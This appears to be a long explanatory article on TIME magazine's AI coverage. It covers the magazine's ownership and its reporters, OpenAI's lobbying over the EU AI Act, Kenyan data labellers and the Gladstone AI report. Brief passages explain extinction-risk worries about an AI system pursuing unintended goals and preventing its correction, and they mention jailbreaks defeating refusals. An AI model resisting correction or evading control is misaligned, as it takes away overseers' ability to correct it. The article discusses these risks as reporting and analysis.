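# TIME magazine as investigator of AI companies and publisher of warnings about AI

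## What TIME has published about AI since 2023

Since early 2023, the American news magazine TIME has investigated the conduct of AI companies, printed an essay calling for AI development to stop, and published yearly lists honouring the people who run those companies. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, and his wife Lynne have owned TIME since 2018. The Benioffs have invested in AI start-ups, and Salesforce has invested in Anthropic, one of the companies TIME writes about.

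### The newsroom and the business

Sam Jacobs has been editor in chief since 2023. In the note to staff that TIME published when he got the job, he thanked the chief executive, Jessica Sibley, and, as most new editors do, the owners, "Marc and Lynne". His predecessor, Edward Felsenthal, is now TIME's executive chairman and a senior adviser in the office of Salesforce's chief executive.

TIME's *Press Room* page gave the magazine's print circulation in August 2026 as 1 million in the United States and 1.15 million worldwide, with more than 1.1 million people reading its email newsletters. A digital subscription costs only $20 a year, and a growing share of TIME's revenue comes from events. Katz (2026), in *Why Publishers Need Live Events Strategies to Thrive*, reported that the company expected events and the related digital revenue to make up half of its 2026 revenue, up from 28% in 2023.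 It planned 47 events for 2026, compared with 11 held in 2022.

Lists help that business because events need guests whom other people want to meet. When TIME (2026) announced a new list of technology executives in September, it described the project as an editorial platform for "recognizing and convening" influential leaders. Dan Macsai, who spoke for the project, called it a "franchise" and looked forward to welcoming more business figures into "the TIME community". Macsai is both executive editor and chief strategy officer, so he holds senior posts in both the journalism and the company's planning.

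That arrangement does not fit easily with the customs of American news organisations, which try to keep reporting apart from opinion, commercial work and the owner's interests. Reporters and their editors decide what is news and are supposed to have no stake in how a story comes out. An opinion article is signed and argues its author's view. A publication usually takes a position of its own in an unsigned editorial or a statement from the editor, and only then can a reader speak of an endorsement. A separate staff sells advertising and sponsorship, and readers should be able to tell at a glance what someone has paid for. The owner appoints the people at the top and sets the budget but does not order stories or stop them. Apart from rules against disguised advertising, American law does not require any of this, so each publication enforces these customs itself.

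TIME visibly follows parts of the custom. The page for its 2026 list of influential people in AI labels a block of text about the bank Ally "Sponsored content" and identifies Ally as its source. Fortune's *Salesforce Founder Marc Benioff to Buy TIME, Following Jeff Bezos Into Publishing* (2018) reported that the owners had agreed to buy the magazine for $190 million in cash, and O'Dwyer's *Salesforce CEO Makes Time for Time* (2018) reported their promise to stay out of daily operations and editorial direction. Outsiders can't easily check whether an owner keeps such a promise, since an intervention would normally happen in private.

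### The reporters

Four journalists do much of TIME's work on AI. The best known is Billy Perrigo, a correspondent in London who came to the subject from reporting on labour. *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, his investigation of the people who moderate content for Facebook in Africa, made him a finalist for the 2022 Orwell Prize, a British award for political writing. Another of his shortlisted pieces reported that Facebook's moderators in Kenya would get a pay rise after TIME's investigation. The Orwell Foundation's *Billy Perrigo* page describes his main interest as how technology companies restructure power and how this affects workers, marginalised communities and people in postcolonial states.

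He has kept up that line of work. TIME's *Billy Perrigo* page includes a March 2026 story on the mental health of African content moderators, an exclusive on Anthropic abandoning a safety pledge, and a June article on whether the Cold War holds lessons for slowing AI down. Together they seem more like the work of a reporter who distrusts large technology companies and covers them on a range of subjects than of a specialist in catastrophic risk.

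Harry Booth, also in London, joined in 2024, according to London Tech Week's *Harry Booth* page. He writes In the Loop, TIME's twice-weekly newsletter on AI. TIME's *Harry Booth* page shows that in July 2026 he covered safety rankings in which no AI company earned an A, but ten days later he wrote about an unpopular Anthropic advertising campaign, which the article's summary called more candid than most AI marketing. TIME advertises In the Loop's readership as concentrated in communications, reputation, corporate affairs, advisory work and technology. Some of those readers presumably manage the reputations of companies Booth covers.

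Andrew R. Chow has a wider beat, which TIME's *Andrew R. Chow* page lists as crypto, AI, technology regulation and culture. According to TIME's *Tharin Pillay* page, Pillay is an editorial fellow supported by the Tarbell Fellowship, a programme that funds journalists who cover AI. Outside money therefore helps pay for TIME's AI coverage, and anyone who suspects the magazine of campaigning would want to know who gives it and on what terms. Pillay's published work does little to back up that suspicion. His stories from 2026 cover whether AI systems have minds, why chatbots develop personalities, and why the best models play Pokémon badly.

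All four also write for the lists. For TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026), Perrigo wrote the entry on Dario and Daniela Amodei, co-founders of Anthropic, six months after his exclusive about the company's safety pledge. He also wrote the entry on Josh Payne, who runs the data-centre company Nscale, having reported on its Norwegian site in June.

### Frontier labs and existential risk

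Much of this coverage concerns frontier labs, the small group of companies that develop the most capable AI models of their day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, and a company that stops keeping up drops out of the group. The term is narrower than "AI company". TechNode's *ByteDance, Zhipu AI, and Alibaba named to TIME's top 10 most influential* (2026) lists the ten AI companies that TIME judged most influential in April 2026. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, but also Hugging Face, which mainly hosts models that other people have built.

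Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The worry arises because developers train a model on examples and feedback instead of programming its behaviour line by line, and they cannot yet inspect the result well enough to be sure what it will pursue in a new situation. If such a system became much more capable than people and pursued something its makers did not intend, it might be able to prevent anyone from correcting it. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think talk of extinction distracts from harms already under way, such as fraud or badly paid labour, and flatters the companies by making their products sound almost magical.

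The heads of AI labs have voiced this worry themselves. In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (Jacobs, 2023) pointed out that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was among them. It is therefore hard to tell where a publication stands from its coverage of extinction risk. A journalist who reports the warning may be alarming the public about the industry or passing on what the industry's own leaders believe, and a hostile critic can object to either.

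### The sequence of events

- February 2023: Generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, reached TIME's cover for the first time, with a story by Chow and Perrigo.
- March 2023: TIME published the essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety advocate, that called for a shutdown of AI development.
- May 2023: TIME prepared an issue whose cover asked whether AI could mean the end of humanity. It went online days after the extinction statement.
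- June 2023: Perrigo reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act.
- September 2023: TIME published its first TIME100 AI, a list of the people it judged most influential in the field.
- December 2024: After reports of talks about selling TIME, Benioff said there was "no deal on the table", according to Fortune's *Salesforce’s Benioff says ‘no deal’ to sell Time magazine* (2024).
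- December 2025: TIME chose the "Architects of AI" as its Person of the Year, as Catalini (2025), in *Time names ‘Architects of AI’ as its 2025 Person of the Year*, reported.
- February 2026: Perrigo published the exclusive on Anthropic's safety pledge.
- August 2026: TIME published the fourth TIME100 AI, which Jacobs (2026), in *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI*, presented as adding to "our community of AI leaders".

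In June 2023, TIME published both the lobbying report and a cover story announcing its list of the hundred most influential companies. Altman gave Felsenthal an interview for the cover story. He said he was very optimistic about AI and also prepared for things to go "super wrong".

### Three meanings of "dual role"

People who say that TIME plays a dual role in AI may be making any of three complaints, and evidence for one may not support another.

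Printing Yudkowsky's essay does not establish that TIME campaigns about AI risk while reporting on it, because publications print opinions they reject. A critic would need to find TIME taking a side in its own name, or a pattern such as opinion articles that nearly all argue one way or news stories that treat a disputed forecast as settled. The closest the 2023 letter comes to stating TIME's own view is Jacobs's remark that its journalists had tried to stress how fast AI was growing, which he called "the most important thing to understand about AI". That is a debatable editorial judgement, but Jacobs was not asking anyone to stop developing AI, and an investor in AI could have agreed with him. He supported the remark with a quotation from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who was marvelling at the pace of innovation.

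Another possible complaint is that TIME scrutinises and celebrates the same companies. The overlap is visible in the bylines. TIME can answer that its lists measure influence, not merit, and the 2023 list gives that answer some support. It included Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, and Sneha Revanur, the 18-year-old leader of a youth movement for ethical AI. Companies nonetheless treat a place on a list as a prize. After TIME put Alphabet among its hundred most influential companies in April 2026, Google reposted Chow's article on its blog, under the heading *Alphabet is one of TIME’s 100 most influential companies of 2026* (2026). The passage Google picked out says that the company's early bets on AI "have paid off, and then some". It remains unclear whether the honours change the reporting. Evidence of that would be a story that editors softened or held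 back to protect a guest list, or an interview that a company granted on condition of favourable treatment.

The remaining complaint concerns TIME's owner. A conflict of interest exists when a private interest could sway a professional judgement, whether or not it does, and TIME has one by that definition. Jacobs told readers in 2023 that the Benioffs and Salesforce had invested in AI companies, and said that TIME had disclosed the investments where they were relevant. To show that the investments have changed what TIME prints, a critic would need evidence of an instruction from the owner, a story that disappeared, or consistently gentler treatment of the companies in which Benioff or Salesforce has money. The February 2026 exclusive is slight evidence against such influence, since an investor in Anthropic would not want the headline "Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge". The evidence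 is only slight because a company with bad news sometimes gives it to a single outlet in the hope of a fuller hearing.

The complaints about campaigning and about ownership also conflict. A halt to AI development would damage the owner's investments, so the more TIME seemed to press for one, the less it would seem to serve those investments. Both complaints could still be right, since Anthropic presents itself as the safety-conscious lab and public fear of AI could in principle help it against less cautious rivals. But that is a theory about motive, and like the rest, it would need some evidence that the owner's interest changed an editor's decision.

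## The report on OpenAI's lobbying over the EU AI Act

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published on 20 June, reported that OpenAI had tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act while Sam Altman was touring world capitals asking governments to regulate AI. Readers can check much of the story because TIME published OpenAI's main submission in full and the Act has since become law.

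The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The Council, which represents national governments, settled on its version on 6 December 2022, and the elected European Parliament settled on its own on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. The two institutions then negotiated a common version, reaching a deal on 9 December 2023 and signing the Act on 13 June 2024. Perrigo's story came out six days after Parliament's vote, before the negotiations.

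### The documents and their readers

Perrigo used EU freedom of information rules to request documents from the Commission, and obtained official records of two meetings and a paper that OpenAI had sent to officials. Unlike an interview, this method doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. The main evidence came from the Commission's files and doesn't rest on TIME's word, though Salesforce's investment in Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, might make a reader wonder why TIME pursued the story.

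Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they wanted officials to clarify how the Act would sort systems by risk, and worried that it would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. Perrigo also spoke to a Commission source with direct knowledge of the contact, who asked for anonymity because they were not authorized to speak publicly. The source said officials came away thinking that OpenAI, like other large technology companies, feared "overregulation", and added that "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like." The employees had said they knew about the risks and were doing all they could to reduce them, but they did not explicitly argue that this entitled OpenAI to lighter rules.

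Three months later, in September 2022, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page White Paper that commented on four parts of the draft and proposed replacement wording for several of them. TIME published the full document and based most of its story on it.

The other meeting record covers 31 March 2023, when OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to officials. An employee stressed the importance of "learning by operating", which means releasing a model and adjusting it according to how the public uses it. OpenAI also told officials that it could instruct a model to refuse requests for information about making dangerous substances. Perrigo pointed out that researchers had got around such refusals with carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks. The passages he quoted from this record include no request to change the Act, so it adds little evidence of lobbying beyond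 showing that the contact continued.

Perrigo asked two outside experts, Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights and Daniel Leufer of Access Now, to read the White Paper. Both knew the Act well, but they worked for organisations that campaign for digital rights, and Perrigo quoted no independent expert who thought OpenAI's requests reasonable. The phrase "water down" is also unfavourable to OpenAI, because it implies that the stricter draft was the proper standard. TIME had already used the phrase, though, in a headline about lobbying by big technology companies in general.

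In a statement to TIME, an OpenAI spokesperson did not dispute the documents but said policymakers had asked for the company's views. The spokesperson said OpenAI had described how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and had drawn on that experience to comment on the draft. The spokesperson added that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then and that OpenAI supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

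### High-risk systems, general-purpose systems and foundation models

"High-risk" is a legal category in the Act. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists two ways a system can qualify. The system can be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, that needs an outside safety check under other EU laws. Or its purpose can appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes deciding who gets into a school or gets a job. The company that puts a high-risk system on the market, called the provider, must meet requirements such as those for transparency, traceability and human oversight. It must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets those requirements.

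The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* directs companies to consider the intended purpose that the provider has specified. This works well for software sold to rank job applicants, but badly for a general-purpose AI system such as GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 could summarise, classify, translate and answer questions, and a customer could use it to build either a recipe app or a recruitment tool.

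Lawmakers could put the burden on the company that makes such a system or on the company that uses it for a sensitive purpose. Microsoft and Google had already lobbied for the latter. They can fairly argue that a developer can't foresee every use. But as Perrigo noted, the developer is often the larger company, and it usually knows far more about how the model works than its customers do.

Parliament's June 2023 text introduced a separate category for "foundation models", powerful models trained on large quantities of data. The enacted Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models" instead. A model is the trained network, while a system is what a company builds around it for people to use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's models.

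### What OpenAI asked for and what happened

In June 2022, while chairing the Council, France proposed text that would bring general-purpose systems under the Act. A provider would be exempt if its instructions excluded all high-risk uses, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this exception gave companies an incentive not to study how people might misuse their products, because they would lose the exemption if they found such reasons.

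The company proposed replacing the clause with one that would exempt a provider if it excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it. Leufer summarized the whole paper as "trust us to self-regulate". That is a little unfair to this passage, because the assessments would have become a legal condition of the exemption. But OpenAI's wording did not require anyone outside the company to check them. The objection about perverse incentives was a good one, but the remedy was also convenient for OpenAI, which believed it already met the terms of the exemption.

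Perrigo reported that Parliament's June 2023 text dropped earlier wording suggesting that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. Providers of foundation models would instead have a smaller set of duties, including preventing illegal content, disclosing whether they had trained on copyrighted material and assessing risks. OpenAI had not proposed a separate category for these models in the White Paper, but it told TIME that it had supported this one.

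The enacted law keeps the separation. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists what providers of general-purpose models must do:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request;
- explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

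Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger that a very capable model could do serious harm across the EU, for instance to public health or security. According to the European Commission, the law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. Unless that argument succeeds, the provider has to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

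OpenAI thus avoided the high-risk label for its models but did not get the exemption it had drafted. The final law came closer to the position Microsoft and Google had argued for. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties for it. Callaghan Innovation's *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI*, written for New Zealand businesses, says the models' wide range of potential uses is why the Act does not class them as high-risk.

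In April 2022, two committees of the European Parliament published a draft report that proposed classifying AI systems as high-risk if they produced text that could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". It proposed a similar rule for realistic audio and video of existing people. OpenAI said these rules could "inadvertently" cover both GPT-3 and its image generator DALL-E, whatever people used them for. It recommended relying instead on the Act's transparency article, which lawmakers could amend if necessary, and suggested watermarks or a way for providers to confirm that their systems had made a given item.

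Parliament's June 2023 text left out the committees' amendment. "They got what they asked for," Chander told Perrigo. She said OpenAI had used the public benefits of AI to "mask their financial interest" in weaker rules. OpenAI surely had a financial interest, but that does not make its argument bad. The amendment would have put a program that wrote convincing birthday greetings in the same legal class as one that chose whom to hire.

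The final law deals with the problem through disclosure, roughly as OpenAI suggested. Article 50 requires providers of generative systems to mark their output as artificial. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gave systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply. In July, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) described the metadata and watermarks that the company used for images and was extending to audio. OpenAI was still working on measures for other kinds of output, including text.

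The draft required a new conformity assessment whenever a provider made a "substantial modification" to a system. OpenAI feared that this would delay safety fixes, such as updates to a filter that has to keep up with changing forms of hate speech. It asked lawmakers to exempt changes made for safety, provided the provider did not reasonably expect them to harm anyone's health, safety or rights. Under this proposal, if harm appeared later, the provider would undo the change and get an assessment before trying again. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that the assessments might not apply to it as a maker of general-purpose systems, though they could apply to products that it or its customers built.

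Perrigo described this request but not its outcome. OpenAI did not get what it asked for. The enacted definition of a substantial modification covers changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, if they affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. A company can therefore plan some updates in advance, but it gets no general exemption for changes that improve safety. Under the 2026 amendment, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply can stay there without meeting them until the provider significantly changes its design. The amendment's explanation of this rule also makes no exception for changes that improve safety.

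OpenAI agreed that a system should count as high-risk if it made hiring decisions or supplied a primary input to them. It wanted to exclude systems that helped a person write a job description or draft exam questions, and it proposed limiting Annex III's two entries on education and employment to uses with "a material impact on a person's employment or educational opportunities". After OpenAI shared these concerns, lawmakers added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. Leufer said the exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

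The final law kept this exemption in Article 6. A system with a purpose listed in Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also meet one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or doing preparatory work for someone else's assessment. The exemption never covers systems that profile people. A provider that uses it must record its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment reduced the information that the provider must register but kept the duty to register.

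The European Commission's later examples come close to OpenAI's. The Commission's *Education and vocational training* page exempts a tool that generates questions for educators to use in judging whether a student is ready for a course. In employment, the final text replaced "advertising vacancies" in the draft with placing targeted job advertisements, which removed the ambiguity that had bothered OpenAI. The Commission classifies as high-risk a system that chooses which social media users see a job advertisement, but not one that only checks an advertisement for discriminatory wording.

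OpenAI had also stressed that a person would review the drafts its system produced. But under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, according to a legal summary published by Mondaq. Software that scores job applicants remains high-risk even if recruiters can override the scores, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. OpenAI had accepted this in 2022.

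### Whether the lobbying changed the law

Perrigo wrote that the lobbying effort "appears to have been a success", reasoning that OpenAI asked for changes and the text then changed in the way it wanted.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI asked for changes, but whether the text changed depends partly on which version one means. Perrigo called the version of 14 June 2023 the "final text" of the law, but it was only Parliament's position for the coming negotiations. A vote in Parliament does sometimes settle the wording. In June 2026, Parliament adopted a position on the AI Act's amendment that it had already agreed with the Council, and that position matched the eventual law (European Parliament, 2026). No such agreement existed in June 2023. Perrigo mentioned the coming negotiations in the same sentence, so a careful reader could tell that the text wasn't settled, but "final" made OpenAI's gains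 sound more secure than they were.

The mistake did not matter much to the outcome. The enacted law does not make general-purpose systems high-risk by default, omits the rule about human-seeming text, and keeps the exemption for systems that only assist. It does put heavier duties on the most capable models, but no one reading the story in June 2023 could have known what those duties would be.

The word "changed" may also be too strong. The rule about human-seeming text was a proposed addition that Parliament did not take up. Lawmakers often drop proposals from large bills, and they could have noticed this one's obvious flaw without OpenAI's help.

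The inference that the text changed because of OpenAI's lobbying is by far the weakest. Google and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, wanted the same thing on general-purpose systems. If three companies ask for a change and lawmakers make it, the change isn't evidence of whose request mattered, or whether any of them did. In addition, OpenAI sent the White Paper to Commission and Council officials, but the text Perrigo offered as evidence of success came from Parliament. OpenAI may well have lobbied members of Parliament too, or officials may have passed its arguments on, but the story documents neither.

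Lawmakers may instead have added the foundation-model category because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, after it had sent the White Paper and before Parliament voted. Millions of people were soon using a general-purpose system, which was reason enough to write separate rules for such technology. This explains the category's late arrival at least as well as a delayed response to a seven-page paper about GPT-3 does.

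The exemption for systems that assist human decisions is the best evidence of OpenAI's influence. Lawmakers added it after OpenAI had raised the issue, it covers the kind of case OpenAI described, and the enacted wording about "materially influencing" a decision resembles the company's "material impact". But "material" is an ordinary legal word, and many software companies would have welcomed the same exemption. TIME's story has no official's note citing the White Paper, no draft that copied its sentences, and no lawmaker's account of being persuaded by it, any of which would make the case much stronger. Its Commission source described what OpenAI said in a meeting and did not credit the company with any change.

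OpenAI's lobbying may have contributed to several of these results, but the published evidence can't show how much. In its headline, TIME claimed only that OpenAI had lobbied for weaker rules, which the documents support.

### Altman's public calls for regulation

The story was striking largely because Altman had publicly called for regulation. On 16 May 2023, he told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke licences. Leufer said OpenAI told politicians "Please regulate us" but refused when they proposed making its own safety practices legal minimums.

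Those positions can be consistent. Someone who wants licences for the most powerful models can also believe that a tool for drafting job advertisements should not be classed as high-risk. Altman had also criticised the Act publicly. In May 2023 he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of it and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, though he later said the company had no plans to leave. TIME revealed what OpenAI had asked for, and that it had started asking almost a year earlier.

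Altman's proposal to Congress was broad and concerned a licensing system that did not yet exist. In the White Paper, OpenAI was commenting on a bill that was well on its way to becoming law, and nearly every specific change it sought would have reduced the duties on itself or its customers. It did not suggest licensing there, or any comparable new check on its most capable models. OpenAI's views may have changed between September 2022 and May 2023, as the technology did.

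Perrigo did not mention a passage in the White Paper that counts against his story's main finding. In it, OpenAI wrote that new high-risk uses would keep emerging and supported a process for adding them to the list quickly. In the same paragraph, it welcomed a proposal from the Czech presidency of the Council to let the Commission remove uses as well. Including the passage would not have changed the finding, but it would have given readers a fairer idea of the paper.

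The White Paper does not show OpenAI privately opposing the kind of rule Altman was publicly requesting. TIME would have needed such evidence to show hypocrisy in a stronger sense. The final Act comes closest to Altman's proposal in the extra duties it places on the most capable models, although these do not amount to a licence.

### The Act and OpenAI since 2025

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply. On its *EU AI Act* help page, OpenAI presents its published summaries of training content as compliance with Article 53.

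The high-risk rules are taking longer to come into force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. According to the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside other products. The amendment says the delay was needed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the required authorities. It also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

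Because of the delay, the high-risk requirements that OpenAI tried to keep away from its products in 2022 do not yet bind anyone. But OpenAI has had legal duties as a maker of general-purpose models for more than a year, under separate treatment that in 2023 was lighter than the high-risk category would have been.

Later coverage strengthened Perrigo's claim about influence without adding evidence. He wrote that the lobbying "appears to have been a success", but Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* stated that the efforts "have succeeded". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act* also reported success, and repeated the description of Parliament's version as the final text. Both retold TIME's story, so they do not independently confirm it.

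OpenAI's own publications give a better idea of its more recent role in European rule-making. In a 2025 update to *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), OpenAI described itself as actively involved in putting the law into practice. It has since said that it contributed to and endorsed two codes of practice, one on general-purpose models and one on labelling AI-generated content. Providers of general-purpose models can use the first to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, so helping to write it gives a company some say in what compliance means in practice. OpenAI was one of many participants, and it does not identify in its account which provisions, if any, came from it.

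In an economic blueprint for Europe, OpenAI (2026) called the Commission's moves to ease compliance timelines "welcome" and urged further simplification. It also described itself as the first US-based developer to sign the code on general-purpose models. As in 2022, the company's preferences are documented and the law has moved partly toward them. But the EU attributes the delay to late standards and unprepared national authorities, and OpenAI's approval of the delay is not evidence that the company caused it.

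## Investigations, interviews and exclusives: where TIME's stories about AI labs come from

Perrigo obtained the documents on OpenAI's lobbying because the European Commission has to answer requests for its records. AI labs are private companies with no such duty, so a reporter usually needs a source who knows what happens inside them.

An exclusive is a story that one outlet publishes before any other. TIME puts the word at the top of several of its AI stories, but readers can't tell from it how the magazine got the information. An employee may have passed it on against the company's wishes, the company may have offered it, or it may have come from an outsider who wants it made public, such as a campaigner or a consultant with a report to launch.

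Employees who leak documents generally risk their jobs to expose something. The reporter can put the documents to the company and print its reply, though a few unhappy people with selected documents can give a one-sided account. A company that grants access lets the reporter question the people who made a decision and hear reasoning that may not have been written down. In return, the company gets its explanation into the first story and often has some say over when it runs. It also chooses who talks, and it can be less helpful next time. Someone launching a report gets a prominent story that day. The reporter can check what the report recommends, who paid for it and what its writers stand to gain, but can hardly repeat a year of research in the days before publication.

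### The Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI

Less than two months after ChatGPT's release, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) described how OpenAI had made the chatbot fit for public use. GPT-3 was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks because OpenAI had trained it on hundreds of billions of words from the internet. To train a second AI system to recognise and filter out such text, the company needed examples that people had labelled. From November 2021 it sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco firm with staff in Kenya that markets itself as an "ethical AI" company. Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail.

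Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents from Sama and OpenAI, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees who had worked on the project. The employees spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. OpenAI had signed three contracts with Sama worth about $200,000 in total, at a rate of $12.50 an hour. Most of the roughly three dozen people on the project were labellers of the most junior rank. Their basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month (about $170 at the time), and they received roughly $70 more a month because the material was so explicit. After tax they took home at least $1.32 an hour, or $1.44 if they exceeded all their targets. The senior staff who checked their work could take home up to $2 an hour.

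Sama disputed some of this. It said workers earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid the higher amounts. It also said the $12.50 had to cover all its costs. Three of the four employees told Perrigo they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift; Sama put the number at 70. All four said the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan workers had contributed to its detection tool, but said it had set no productivity targets and had left pay and counselling to Sama.

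Readers can't settle the dispute over workloads from the story. The central claim about pay is better supported, since even Sama's lowest figure is close to Perrigo's. His comparison of these wages with the $1.52 an hour that was then the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi is weaker. His figures are after tax, while a legal minimum is normally stated before tax, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

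The documents also showed that in February 2022 Sama began collecting sexual and violent images for a separate OpenAI pilot project. A billing document recorded a batch of 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50. Some of the images carried OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse. OpenAI confirmed that it had received the batch but said it had never intended to collect images of that kind, and blamed a miscommunication. It said it had not opened the material and so could not confirm what it contained. Sama said OpenAI had sent instructions mentioning illegal categories only after the work began.

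Within weeks, Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early, and gave the image project as the reason. The four employees said their managers had instead cited Perrigo's own *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, an investigation of Sama's work for Facebook. TIME had published it on 14 February, and three days later Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that they would be "winding down the OpenAI work". The date fits either explanation, and both may be true.

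Most of the labellers moved to work without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work was "a way to provide for our families". Perrigo could have protected his reputation by leaving this out, since it meant that his earlier exposé might have led to some of Sama's workers losing income. In January 2023, eight days before the OpenAI story, Sama announced that it would stop all content moderation, with the loss of about 200 jobs in Nairobi.

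The OpenAI story came too late to have caused any of this, and its effects are harder to identify. Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* credits the Facebook investigation with a lawsuit in Kenya and a successful vote to form a union, but credits the OpenAI story only with having "energized the conversation" about the industry's practices.

This story was about wages and trauma, which counts against the view that TIME covers AI mainly to spread fear of extinction. The labelling project was itself a safety measure, and a campaigner for AI safety might have preferred not to associate such work with exploitation.

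### The Gladstone AI report

A year later, TIME published an exclusive that suited such campaigners much better. *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, also by Perrigo, appeared on 11 March 2024, the day a company called Gladstone AI released the report the article described. The US State Department had commissioned the report in November 2022 under a $250,000 contract. Gladstone was a four-person firm, founded the year before to write such reports and brief officials on AI safety, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, an interview with its chief executive, Jeremie Harris.

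The report recommended that Congress make it illegal to train an AI model with more than a certain amount of computing power. A new federal agency would set the limit, perhaps just above what had been used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, then among the most capable models. Above a lower limit, labs would need the government's permission to train and release a model. The report also recommended that officials consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, with prison as a possible penalty. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and remove its safeguards. Other recommendations included tighter controls on AI chips and more federal money for alignment research, which tries to make advanced AI safer.

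The authors argued that competition gives labs a reason to neglect safety. The first company to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most tasks at least as well as a person, would probably take most of the economic reward, so each lab has an incentive to hurry. The authors feared that people would use such systems for biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or that nobody would be able to control the systems. Limits on computing power appealed to them because advanced training depends on specialised chips, which a government can track.

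They conceded that this might not work for long. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed limit restricts them less. The authors suggested that the agency could explore blocking the publication of research that makes algorithms more efficient, but admitted that this might harm American industry and be unfeasible. They also warned that overregulation could strengthen foreign chip makers.

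Perrigo helped readers judge the authors' interests. He pointed out that the report urged the government to spend heavily on educating officials about AI, which was Gladstone's business. Jeremie Harris and his brother Edouard had written it with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. Beall had since left to start Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC, or political committee that can raise unlimited sums. The PAC launched the same day as the report and aimed to raise millions of dollars and get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024.

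TIME said it had obtained the report ahead of publication but did not say from whom. The Harris brothers talked to Perrigo, and Beall's group gave him a statement, so the authors probably either supplied the report or welcomed the story. Both the company and the super PAC got national attention on launch day.

The only outside critic in the article was Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Responding to TIME's summary of the proposed training limit, he said the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs. He also asked whether a ban on publishing large models would simply send open-source developers to Europe. He questioned whether the proposals were practical but did not dispute the danger. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, went a little further in TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned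 AI threat report* (2024), where he saw "a lot of hype" in the subject but also real threats. Neither man argued that the fear of extinction is mistaken.

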